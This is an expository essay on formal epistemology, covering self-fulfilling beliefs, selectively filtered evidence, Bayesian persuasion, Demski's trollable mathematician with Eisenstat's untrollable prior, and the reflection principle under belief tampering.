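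They don't claim to have ruled out bribes in general. Suppose someone has a credence of 90% in one proposition and 50% in another, both matching the chances. If she raises the 90% to 91%, the other proposition will certainly come true, and she can be certain of it. Her expected inaccuracy score over the two falls from 0.17 to about 0.05, and counting compound propositions as well doesn't reverse the result. So the imps' bribe fails because it offers too little accuracy for too large a departure from the chances, but a mind-reader who asked for a smaller departure could still improve her expected accuracy overall.

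### Are such cases too strange to matter?

Richard Pettigrew, a leading defender of epistemic utility theory, accepts that the pursuit of accuracy can require Emily to deny what she sees. As Marxen explains, Pettigrew adds an *error theory* to explain why this seems so wrong to us. On this account, people judge a credence by checking whether it fits the evidence, because this is far easier than calculating expected accuracy. The shortcut nearly always gives the right result, but we also trust it in the only situations where it goes wrong, bizarre ones in which a credence affects its own accuracy.

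Marxen replies that these situations are common. In his main example, Painful Prep, Sony has to do unpleasant reading before a mathematics course. He will do well if he does it and badly if he doesn't. Whenever he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't face preparing for it, and his history suggests a 50% chance that he will avoid this pessimism. It seems rational for him to have a credence of 50% that he will do badly, which would give him an inaccuracy score of 0.25. But if he became certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly be right, and his score would be close to 0. A theory on which he should adopt whichever credence would turn out most accurate therefore implies that he should be certain he will do badly.

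The despair also extends to his other predictions. If Sony is certain that he will do badly, he can be nearly certain that his average marks will suffer, that he will be upset and that his parents will be frustrated. He would be right about those too, and each additional misfortune he correctly predicts makes certainty look better.

One weakness of this example is that Sony does the reading unless he is too pessimistic, so if he knows that his credence that he won't do it is only 50%, he has some reason to expect that he will. His credence should then be lower, unless he thinks he may lose heart later. Marxen's other examples are harder to fault. Friedrich finds about 40% of his working days terrible because of things like his commute and his boss, but whenever he is certain that a day will be terrible, he becomes depressed and it is. A credence of 40% has an expected score of about 0.24,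 and certainty scores 0. In another example, a person who is unsure whether he will use his new toothbrush again would throw it away if he became sure that he wouldn't. People can be in these positions without a mind-reader, and it is hard to believe that our judgement fails in all of them.

Joyce has proposed a different defence, which Marxen also describes. Credences exist to be used, so a set of them can show another set to be irrational only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent has adopted it. The bribed Emily's credences fail this test, because once she has denied that there is a child on the grass, the others are sure to come out, and certainty in all six would be more accurate. Her bribed credences therefore don't show that it is irrational to believe in the child she sees. But Friedrich's certainty passes the test, because once he is certain of a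 terrible day, certainty is the most accurate credence he could have. Requiring ratifiability therefore rules out trade-offs between propositions but not beliefs that make themselves true.

Marxen also questions why only present accuracy should count, using the example of Tamara, a physicist who has just received strong evidence that her son has committed a horrific crime. If she believes it, she will be too distressed to finish a grant application that would let her answer most of her research questions. By refusing to believe one well-supported proposition today, she could have accurate credences about hundreds of others in later years. If accuracy is a goal, this exchange seems worthwhile. Joyce and Weatherson reject it because they defend the rule that one should have the credences that best track the truth now. Marxen replies that nobody who treats accuracy as an aim has explained why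 the aim should be limited to the present.

### When the evidence leaves the matter open

The evidence gives Emily a clear answer about the child and Friedrich a reasonably clear one about his day. It gives Bob no answer, because any credence he adopted would be correct.

In the nineteenth century, William James discussed a climber in this position. The climber can escape from a ledge in the Alps only by a dangerous leap, and confidence will help him make it. Carr quotes James as writing, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself." If the climber doubts, he will also be right, because he will fall. James concluded that the climber may believe what he needs to believe. But survival is a good reason to want the belief, whether or not it is a reason to think the belief true, and the example combines these two questions. Carr raises the same worry about her handstand example,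 since the pupil presumably wants to be able to do a handstand.

David Velleman used a similar idea in 1989 to explain how people know what they are about to do. If believing that she will go for a walk would lead a woman to go, and believing that she will stay at home would lead her to stay, then whichever belief she forms would be true. She is free to form either without waiting for evidence. A critic can object that before she forms the belief, she has no more evidence for one than for the other, so forming it looks like wishful thinking that happens to come true.

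These cases also matter to a dispute over *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can make more than one response rational. In 2015 Matthew Kopec offered self-fulfilling belief as a counterexample to the opposite view. Konek and Levinstein are also permissive about Bob, since they conclude that he may have any credence. Carr disagrees with Greaves's suggestion that only certainty is rational for Bob, and treats the pupil's 50% as a reasonable credence. Marxen denies that a credence becomes rational just because having it would make it accurate. This denial is persuasive in Friedrich's case, because his record supports a credence of about 40%, but less so in Bob's, because he has no record to support any particular credence.

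One proposal lets evidence and preference each settle the part that suits it. Abram Demski, who wrote the story of the Predict-O-Matic, calls it FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory". The agent doesn't start with a single prior. She starts with a function b that takes any credences p she might have and gives the probabilities that would be correct if she had them. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b gives the same result for every p. She then follows two rules:

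- Her credences must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
- If there are several fixed points, she chooses the one with the highest expected utility, in terms of whatever she cares about.

Emily has to believe that there is a child in front of her, since b assigns this probability 1 whatever she thinks. Alice has to have a credence of 50%. Bob may choose any credence, and he will choose 100% if he wants to live. In the earlier bank example, which had fixed points at about 6%, 50% and 94%, a single agent whose own credence had that effect would choose 6% if she wanted the bank to survive. This method also fails for Caie's proposition, which has no fixed point.

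FixDT requires beliefs to be accurate and lets the agent's other aims decide between equally accurate ones, so it never rewards an agent for choosing a disaster because the disaster is easy to predict. But the agent has to be right about b, the function that gives the chance resulting from each credence, and her experience covers only the credences she has had. Suppose confidence helps Bob less than he thinks, and his real chance of clearing the chasm is 0.3 + 0.3x, where x is his credence that he will clear it. The only correct credence is about 43%. If he wrongly believes that his chance will always equal his credence, every credence seems accurate to him, so he makes himself certain of success and jumps with a 40% chance of falling.

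## Can someone who says only true things mislead a Bayesian?

A salesman usually can't change the facts, as Bob's and Emily's beliefs did, but he can choose which ones to mention. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, a clever arguer is trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he doesn't have to tell the buyer everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one.

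Suppose the box has ten marks, each either blue or red. Each mark is blue with probability 2/3 if there is a diamond and 1/3 if there isn't, so a blue mark doubles the odds of a diamond and a red one halves them. The buyer starts with a credence of 50%, and the seller shows her three blue marks. If she updates only on the colour of those three, the odds rise to 8 to 1 and her credence to 89%. But if she knows that he would have shown her every blue mark, she can infer that the other seven are red. The odds are then 2³ × (½)⁷ = 1/16, and her credence should be about 6%.

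A source's *protocol* is the rule it uses to decide what to show. The buyer's evidence includes the seller's choice of what to tell her, as it did with the neighbour who sells umbrellas.

### When the selection can be ignored

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, Monty, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers her door 2 instead. If she conditionalizes on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3, she will have a credence of ½ in each remaining door. That would be correct if she had opened door 3 herself and happened to find a goat.

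But Monty always opens a door that has a goat behind it and that she didn't pick. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3. After he has opened it,

credence in door 2 = 1/(1 + q)

When she sees the goat, her credence in door 2 should depend on how he chooses which door to open. If he tosses a coin, q is ½ and her credence should be 2/3. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, her credence should be ½. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, she should be certain that the car is behind door 2.

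Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, distinguish a "naive space", which lists only the places where the car might be, from a "sophisticated space", which also includes what Monty might do. Conditionalization always gives the right answer in the sophisticated space. It gives the right answer in the naive space only under a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*. For a message U, the condition is that

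P(the source shows U given w) is the same for every possible state of the world w in which U is true

A Bayesian updates by multiplying her prior in each state by the probability that the source would show U in that state, then normalizing. If that probability is the same in every state where U is true, it cancels out, and the result is the same as conditionalizing on U alone.

Monty can't satisfy the condition for both of his possible messages. He always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so he would also have to always open it when the car is behind door 1. But then he would never open door 2 when the car is behind door 1, although he always opens it when the car is behind door 3. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds under every protocol only if no two possible messages can both be true. Overlapping messages like Monty's satisfy it only in special cases.

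A Bayesian can take a true answer at face value if the source chose the question before looking at the answer and would have reported the answer whatever it was. In the damp bedroom example, if the letting agent had rolled a die to choose which room to photograph and had sent the picture whatever it showed, the tenant could have taken it at face value.

It is hard to tell from the messages alone whether the selection is harmless. In a drug trial, for example, some patients drop out before their blood pressure is measured again. Researchers often assume that the drug affected these patients in the same way as the others, which is a form of coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real trial in which physicians thought the effects had been very different. The recorded data can't refute the assumption, because Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any frequencies of a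 finite set of messages are compatible with it. Similarly, a viewer who noted which doors Monty opened, but not where the car was, could keep the assumption by supposing that the car is never behind the door the player picks, and would have to look behind the doors to find out that this was wrong.

Someone who doesn't know the protocol can divide her credence among several possible ones. Sometimes she doesn't need to know it. The formula for door 2 never gives less than ½, so the player is at least as likely to win by switching as by staying, whatever Monty's habits are. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for cases where selection does matter but the observer doesn't know how it works.

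### What a known protocol rules out

A Bayesian who does know the protocol has a guarantee against being pushed in a chosen direction. Let m stand for each thing the source might do, including staying silent. Her expected credence in A after she has observed m is

Σ P(m) × P(A given m) = Σ P(A and m) = P(A)

The player's expected new credence equals her old one. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. Suppose Monty opens door 3 whenever he can. He does so in 2/3 of games, and her credence in door 1 is then ½. In the remaining third he opens door 2, so she knows the car is behind door 3 and her credence in door 1 falls to 0. The average is 2/3 × ½ = 1/3, her original credence.

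The seller of the box faces the same limit if the buyer knows his protocol. The more a large number of blue marks would raise her confidence that the box contains the diamond, the more a small number has to lower it.

### A prosecutor who deceives nobody

The guarantee covers her beliefs but not her actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge who both have a prior of 0.3 that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the judge knows what he chose, and he must report the full result truthfully.

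With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect test, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 0 | 40 | 0 |

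She convicts all 60 who test positive, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good to her. If she didn't, a slightly lower rate of false positives would persuade her.)

The judge is never deceived. Exactly half the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty, and her average credence in guilt over all the defendants is 0.6 × 50% = 30%, the same as her prior. Among the innocent defendants, her average credence in guilt falls from 30% to about 21%.

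The prosecutor exploits the judge's abrupt switch from acquittal to conviction at 50%. She would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so he loses no convictions when a negative result lowers her credence to 0. Her credence must still average 30% across results, so these negative results let him raise it to 50% more often. Kamenica and Gentzkow find his best test by graphing the chance of conviction against the judge's credence. The chance is 0 below 50% and 1 from there on. If a test leaves her with one of two credences, the overall chance of conviction is the height, at the prior of 30%, of the straight line between the corresponding points. The line between credences of 0 and 50% has a height of 0.6 there, and no other such line is higher.

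The investigation does not make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she is right about all 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

This result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide the test's design or an unfavorable outcome. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that a good track record can replace this requirement. Their expert makes a long series of forecasts for a client who doesn't know how they are produced but trusts them as long as they pass a calibration test. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, an expert who knows the true chances can do exactly as well in the long run as Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader. The forecasts have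 to be right on average, but they can reveal less than the expert knows.

In Jain and Perchet's weather example, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, so honest forecasts of rain are 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Suppose the forecaster rents out umbrellas, and a customer takes one whenever the forecast is at least 50%. If he forecasts honestly, she rents an umbrella on half of all days. If he announces 50% every day, he is still calibrated, because it rains on half of all days, but she rents an umbrella every day. Her mistakes rise from 20% of days to 50%. Jain and Perchet point out that someone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as she would by making the same choice every day. This customer does only as well as she would by always carrying an umbrella, which she could do without the forecasts.

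### A judge who is wrong about the test

Now suppose the prosecutor uses the same test, but the judge wrongly assumes that it gives false positives for only 10% of innocent people. After a positive result, her credence in guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

when it should be 0.5. She believes that about 49 of the 60 people she convicts are guilty, but only 30 are. Her average credence over all 100 defendants has risen from 0.30 to 0.49, even though she has conditionalized correctly on a truthful report. The martingale guarantee still describes what she expects to happen, but it no longer describes what does happen, because she is wrong about how often the test is positive. A prosecutor who knew about her mistake could use a test that is positive for everybody. She would then convict all 100 defendants, with 81% confidence each time.

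She has a chance to notice, because she expects 37 positive results in 100 cases and gets 60. If she is sure that only 30% of defendants are guilty, she can work out that the test gives false positives for 43% of innocent people. But if she trusts the test instead, she will conclude that about 56% of defendants are guilty, which would also produce 60 positive results. To choose between these explanations, she needs evidence that doesn't come from the test, such as later confessions.

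### The troll who proves only theorems

A judge who knows the protocol still has to work out what the evidence implies. Probability theory assumes she has already done this, since it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. Some theorists model a less perfect reasoner by giving her a prior over mathematical sentences and treating each proof as new evidence.

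Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who presents only true theorems to a Bayesian, but chooses their order, can push her credence in an unsettled sentence as low as he likes, then as high as he likes, and repeat this forever. Demski calls such a person a *troll*.

The theorem concerns Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The mathematician's credences are computable, meaning that a computer program could calculate them. They respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and no theorem starts with a credence of zero. Let x be any sentence of which she is neither certain nor certain that it is false. The troll proceeds as follows:

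1. He finds a theorem t to which she gives a probability of at most one half, given x.
2. He proves "if x then t" to her. This is a theorem because t is one, and a true sentence follows from anything.
3. She conditionalizes on it. This rules out the possibility that x is true and t false, but none of the possibilities in which x is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half.

Suppose her credence is 0.2 that x and t are both true, 0.3 that x is true and t is false, and 0.5 that x is false. Learning "if x then t" rules out the second case, so her credence in x drops from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Mathematicians sometimes react like this. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Demski notes that learning this may make a person doubt the axiom.

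A suitable t always exists because no program can separate all the theorems from all the sentences that the axioms refute. If her credence given x were above one half for every theorem and one half or less for every refutable sentence, a program could separate them by calculating her credences. So either some theorem gets a credence of one half or less, or some refutable sentence gets a credence above one half. In the second case, the negation of that sentence is a theorem with a credence below one half.

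The troll can repeat the trick with her new credences. If her credence in x starts at 50%, ten rounds bring it below 0.1%. He can push it back up by doing the same to the negation of x, and another twenty rounds take it above 99.9%. If the axioms neither prove nor refute x, he can go on forever. If they prove x, he can first make her almost certain that x is false.

In Demski's original proof, the Bayesian updates on the fact that a sentence is provable. That proof assumed a particular logic of provability, which Demski later questioned in the post *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. The simpler proof described here, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, doesn't need that logic.

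The martingale guarantee holds here too, but only relative to her own probabilities. She gave a probability of 0.3 to "if x then t" being false, and learning that it was false would have made her certain of x. Her expected credence was therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 0.5, the same as her starting credence. But t is a theorem, so "if x then t" could not have been false, and the troll relies on her not yet being able to see such impossibilities.

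### Why she can't defend herself by predicting him

The buyer of the box protected herself by modelling the seller. Someone suggested a similar defence to Demski. If the mathematician expects the troll to show her evidence against x, she might need to change her mind only when that evidence is surprisingly strong.

Suppose x is a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and the troll goes through the theorems one by one, proving "if x then t" for each theorem t. This implication is certain to be true if x is false, but if x is true, it is true only if t is. So each proof multiplies the Bayesian's odds of x by her current probability for t given x. Her odds stay about the same only if that probability is close to 1.

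Multiplying all these numbers gives the probability she initially assigned, given x, to every theorem of arithmetic being true at once. The odds of x stay above some positive level only if this probability is greater than zero, and no computable prior that respects the rules of logic can make it so. If one did, a program could use it to pick sentences at random and have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. Her credence in x therefore sinks towards zero.

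This troll can be a short, entirely predictable program, and the mathematician can have far more computing power than he does. She may even know which sentence he will prove next. To keep his proofs from swaying her, she would need to be confident of the theorems before he proved them, and her confidence would have to grow quickly enough to cover all of arithmetic.

If she found all the proofs first, the troll would have nothing new to show her. But she would have to choose an order in which to look for them, and a bad order could swing her credences in the same way. Demski worried more about mathematicians who troll themselves like this than about an actual opponent.

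### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way out, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's mathematician imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time, and she builds her prior from a story about how it picks them:

1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive probability.
2. Draw a sentence from μ, and make it the first announcement.
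3. Keep drawing. Discard any sentence that contradicts earlier announcements by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone, which a program can check. Add the others to the list.
4. Her credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears anywhere on this endless list.

When someone proves S to a Bayesian as the nth theorem, she conditionalizes on "the nth announcement is S". This is stronger than S, just as "Monty opened door 3" is stronger than "there is a goat behind door 3".

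As long as the announcements so far don't settle x, the next one will be x with probability at least μ(x) and "not x" with probability at least μ(not x). Her credence in x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 1%, the troll can't push her credence below 1% or above 99% without settling x.

A small example shows how the troll loses influence. Suppose he has proved that x implies each of ten sentences, and that the only sentences nature could still draw are x, those ten and the negations of all eleven, each with the same probability. A mathematician who began at 50%, treated the ten sentences as independent coin tosses and conditionalized on the implications alone would now have a credence in x of less than 0.1%. Eisenstat's mathematician would have about 9%, the chance that nature announces x before it announces "not x" or the negation of any of the ten.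 If x were false, the implications would all be true, but nature would not be certain to announce them, so hearing them is weaker evidence against x.

Her credences also converge. She expects nature to announce x or its negation before it gets to most of the sentences with tiny probabilities under μ. So once she has learned how x is related to the more probable sentences, a new theorem linking x to an improbable one hardly changes her credence in x. The limits of her credences depend only on which theorems she eventually hears, not on their order. If she hears every theorem of arithmetic, she ends up giving probability 1 to all of them together.

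Eisenstat's mathematician gets this stability from a fixed assumption about her source, which also keeps her from learning that she is dealing with a troll. After a thousand proofs chosen to lower her confidence in x, she still expects the next sentence to come from μ. She can also believe sentences that contradict each other in ways that simple logic doesn't reveal, until somebody proves the contradiction. Because she assumes that nature draws sentences one at a time, she has trouble believing in infinite patterns. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* addresses this last problem by drawing programs that print whole lists of sentences. Logical induction, which is not strictly Bayesian, also resists trolling.

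The limits on the troll are also weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1% or more. For any other sentence, the guarantee doesn't stop him from pushing her credence below 1%.

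## How should an agent reason if she expects her beliefs to be tampered with?

The troll needed a real theorem for every step, and the prosecutor had to report real test results, but a casino can make a gambler more confident without giving him any evidence, by serving him free drinks. If he knows beforehand how the drinks will affect him, he has to decide while still sober how much weight to give the opinions he will hold when drunk.

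In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such decisions, the *reflection principle*:

P(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r

Suppose a woman thinks that tomorrow morning her credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The principle requires her credence now to be the average, 0.6. By following it, she treats her later self as an expert, which seems sensible if she will have seen the sky by then. The judge who knew how the prosecutor's test worked also satisfied the principle, because her possible later credences averaged 0.3, her prior.

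### A bookmaker who waits a day

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her credence in A will be 0.9 tomorrow. Given that it will be, however, her credence in A today is only 0.3. A bookmaker deals with her in tickets that pay £1 if A is true:

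- Today he buys a ticket from her for 30p, on the understanding that the sale is off unless her credence tomorrow is 0.9.
- Today she also bets him 30p, at even odds, that her credence tomorrow will be 0.9.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.9, he sells her a ticket for 90p.

She loses 30p whether or not her credence rises to 0.9. If it does, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out, but she sold one for 30p and bought the other for 90p, so she loses 60p on the tickets and wins back 30p on the side bet. If it doesn't, the ticket sale is called off and she loses 30p on the side bet.

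David Lewis had devised a very similar Dutch book against people who don't conditionalize. Philosophers who came to doubt the reflection principle therefore worried that they would also have to give up one of the best-known arguments for conditionalization.

### Later opinions that deserve no trust

In 1991 David Christensen described an imaginary drug, LSQ, which gives anyone who takes it a credence of 0.99 that she can fly by flapping her arms. If a woman is certain that she will take LSQ, she knows that her credence tomorrow will be 0.99. The reflection principle then requires her to be 99% confident today that she can fly, even though taking the drug is no evidence that she can.

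Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. In an example from William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti expects that he will later forget what he had for dinner and remember only that he eats spaghetti 10% of the time. He should not lower his present credence that he is eating spaghetti to 0.1.

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Van Fraassen replied by arguing, without using Dutch books, that anyone who conditionalizes must also satisfy reflection. Jonathan Weisberg later pointed out that this follows only if the agent is certain that she will go on conditionalizing and that she will know her own credences when she does. Someone who expects to take LSQ is not certain of this.

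A case that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003 requires no actual tampering. Some monks are taking a traveller to Shangri-La and toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, they go through the mountains. If it lands tails, they go by sea, and at the end they replace her memories of the sea with memories of mountains. The coin lands heads. While she is on the mountain path, she can see where she is and is certain of it. When she arrives, she has memories of mountains, but she would have had them on either route, so

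P(mountains given mountain memories)
= (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

"Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" (Arntzenius, 2003) describes a traveller who goes to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. She knows that if she goes by sea, her memories of the journey will be replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains. Suppose the coin lands heads. On the mountain path, she can see where she is and should be certain of heads. Once she arrives, she should lose that certainty even though nobody has altered her memory, because she would remember the mountains either way. She can foresee this while on the path, but she should still trust what she sees there.

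Ordinary conditionalization can't produce this drop, because once her credence in A is 1, it stays at 1 whatever further evidence she conditionalizes on. The essay *Person moments make sense of anthropics* claims that conditionalizing is enough for cases like Shangri-La. One way to defend that position is to have the traveller start again at each moment from the prior she held before the coin toss and conditionalize on the evidence she has at that moment, as in the calculation above. This gives the right answer, but she no longer reaches her credences on arrival by updating the ones she had on the path. On either account, she can lose a piece of knowledge merely because she knows that a manipulator might have acted.

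### When to trust one's later self

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, works out when the principle does hold. A person must satisfy it for a proposition A if she is certain of two things:

- She will conditionalize on whatever she learns, at least as far as A is concerned.
- Whatever she learns will be true.

Christensen's drug could violate either condition, by making the agent overrate her evidence or by making her seem to hear God announce that she can fly.

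The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences, that she is certain conditionalization is the right way to update, and that her possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case. Suppose her credence in A tomorrow will be r. If both conditions hold, she will have learned some true evidence E for which her present credence in A given E is r. Several possible bodies of evidence may meet this description, but her present credence in A, given that tomorrow's credence will be r, is an average of her present credences in A given each of them, so it is also r.

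Few people can be certain of either condition. For everyone else, Briggs subtracts a correction D from the later credence:

P(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which r exceeds the credence her evidence would support, across all the ways she might arrive at r, weighted by how likely each is. If she expects to be too confident, D is positive. With LSQ, if no evidence could make it reasonable to believe that she can fly, D is 0.99 minus her present credence. Subtracting D from an r of 0.99 leaves her present credence, so she should keep it.

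The formula follows from the laws of probability alone, so it can't determine how likely tampering is, but it can divide a hard question into easier ones. In Patrick Maher's example, a woman is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and half his guesses will be right. So in 100 cases in which he convinces her that the coin landed heads, it will have landed heads in about 90 + 5 = 95. D is 0.05, and her credence in heads today, given that Persi will make her certain of it, should be 0.95.

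D can also be zero by luck, when the errors an agent expects to make cancel out. If she thinks she will overrate her evidence about as often, and by about as much, as she underrates it, she will satisfy reflection even if she has no confidence in her later judgement.

Expecting to change one's mind is not enough to justify a correction. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects to learn only truths and to respond to them properly, the doubts she foresees should lower her confidence now, before the contrary evidence arrives.

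### Incoherence and self-doubt

The bookmaker still takes 30p from a person who violates the reflection principle for good reasons. Christensen responded by rejecting every Dutch book argument with bets placed at different times, because a person who disagrees with her later self is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree with each other. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since nobody could plan or draw conclusions if her earlier and later selves had no more in common than two strangers.

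Briggs instead separates Dutch books that reveal *incoherence* from those that reveal only *self-doubt*. A man who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. If he only suspects that he holds both beliefs, he is doubting himself, and his suspicion may be correct and supported by good evidence.

Briggs tells the two apart by keeping the bets fixed and asking how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the person's credences are different. Bets that reveal incoherence lose in all of them. Suppose the woman's credence does not rise to 0.9, so she makes only the first two bets and loses 30p. If her credence had risen and A had been false, the same two bets would have won her 60p, with 30p from selling a worthless ticket and 30p from the side bet. Her loss therefore reveals only self-doubt. Lewis's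 bets against a person who doesn't conditionalize lose in every situation, provided she can't be mistaken about her evidence.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Michael Rescorla reaches a similar verdict by looking at what the bookmaker has to know. The bookmaker must find out tomorrow whether her credence is 0.9. If it is but he thinks otherwise, he won't sell her the second ticket, and she will make 60p if A is false. Her loss is certain only if he can't be wrong about her credence. Rescorla then considers cases where the person and the bookmaker both become certain of the same proposition, which may be false. In these cases, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone who has coherent credences and conditionalizes, even if she violates reflection, but he can guarantee one from anyone who updates by a different rule.

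A bookmaker who had supplied the LSQ himself would rarely misjudge her credence, and he could expect to win money from her. But obeying the reflection principle would not protect her, because she would then be willing to pay 99p today for a ticket that pays £1 if she can fly.

### A visit to a hypnotist

An investor has a credence of 0.1 that an inventor's engine works, and she is going to visit his workshop tomorrow. If he lets her investigate honestly, there is a 10% chance that her findings will raise her credence to 0.9 and a 90% chance that they will lower it to 1/90, or about 0.01. These average to 0.1, as the reflection principle requires. However, the inventor is a gifted hypnotist. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he will set her credence to 0.9, whether or not the engine works. In 1,000 such visits, she would expect these results:

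| What happens | Her later credence | Engine works | Engine doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inquiry | 0.9 | 72 | 8 |
| Honest inquiry | 1/90 | 8 | 712 |
| Hypnosis | 0.9 | 20 | 180 |

In 280 visits, she comes away with a credence of 0.9 that the engine works, but it works in only 92 of those cases. So her credence today that it works, given that her credence tomorrow will be 0.9, should be 92/280, or about 0.33.

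Briggs's formula gives the same answer. In the 80 honest cases, her evidence supports 0.9. In the 200 hypnosis cases, she has learned nothing about the engine, so 0.9 is too high by 0.8. The average excess over all 280 cases is 0.8 × 200/280 ≈ 0.57, and 0.9 − 0.57 = 0.33.

If she ends up with a credence of 1/90 instead, she can trust it completely, because the hypnotist never gives her that credence. Her average later credence is 0.26, but she has no reason to raise her present credence to that.

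A much smaller risk of hypnosis would still matter. If the risk were 5%, her credence today, conditional on later having a credence of 0.9, should be only about 0.62. At 9%, it should be about one half. Honest inquiry leads her to 0.9 on only one visit in ten, so even occasional hypnosis would account for a large share of the visits that end with that credence.

### What she can do before the visit

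Suppose investing would gain her £1,000 if the engine works and cost her £1,000 if it doesn't. If she leaves the decision to her later self, she will invest after 280 of the 1,000 visits, gaining on 92 and losing on 188. That is an average loss of £96 per visit.

She can avoid the loss by committing to a policy now. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore his pleas until they had passed the sirens. Similarly, she could leave her money with a friend and tell him not to release it tomorrow, however enthusiastic she sounds. But she would also miss the gains from the 80 visits on which honest findings would have made the engine a good investment.

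She could keep those opportunities by writing down her measurements, so that a colleague who stays away from the workshop can check whether they justify a credence of 0.9. If he can always tell, she will invest only after the 80 honest visits, gaining on 72 and losing on 8. Her average gain will be £64 per visit.

She might also leave her later self a note to treat a credence of 0.9 as 0.33. If her later self follows the note and can't tell whether the inventor hypnotized her, she will have a credence of 0.33 after each of the 280 visits. Her possible later credences will again average 0.1, so she will satisfy the reflection principle. But she will have to discount her honest findings as heavily as the inventor's hypnotic suggestions, much as the traveller in Shangri-La had to doubt her genuine memories.

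She may also ignore the note. She can calculate the right discount today because she takes the risk of hypnosis seriously. But a hypnotist who can set her credence in the engine may also be able to set her credence that he hypnotized her. If he lowers that to zero, she can apply Briggs's formula correctly and conclude that there is nothing to discount. She will probably read the note as a sign of how nervous she was when she wrote it. The friend and the colleague are therefore safer than the note, since they don't depend on her remaining suspicious.

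### Can a belief change rationally without evidence one can state?

The colleague's check works because the investor's honest findings consist of propositions that she can write down. *Strict conditionalizers* think all rational learning is like this, because they think a person should change her credences only by becoming certain of some proposition and conditionalizing on it. Their rule excludes changes caused by hypnosis, but it also excludes some innocent ways of changing one's mind.

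The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper begins with a credence of 0.5 that the cloth is green and 0.5 that it is blue. After a look in the dim light, she gives green 0.7. She hasn't become certain of either colour, and she may be unable to put into words what about its appearance affected her. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is

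new P(A) = new P(green) × old P(A given green) + new P(blue) × old P(A given blue)

If she thinks the cloth has an 80% chance of selling if it is green and a 30% chance if it is blue, her credence that it will sell rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The rule assumes that the look changed her mind only about the colour, not about how well each colour sells. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which she becomes certain of one colour.

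Jeffrey called his position *radical probabilism*. Brian Skyrms developed it, and Abram Demski, who described the troll, defended it in a 2020 essay. It suits reasoners who haven't yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. For example, a student who thinks about a difficult sum for an hour may reasonably change her credence in the answer without observing anything new.

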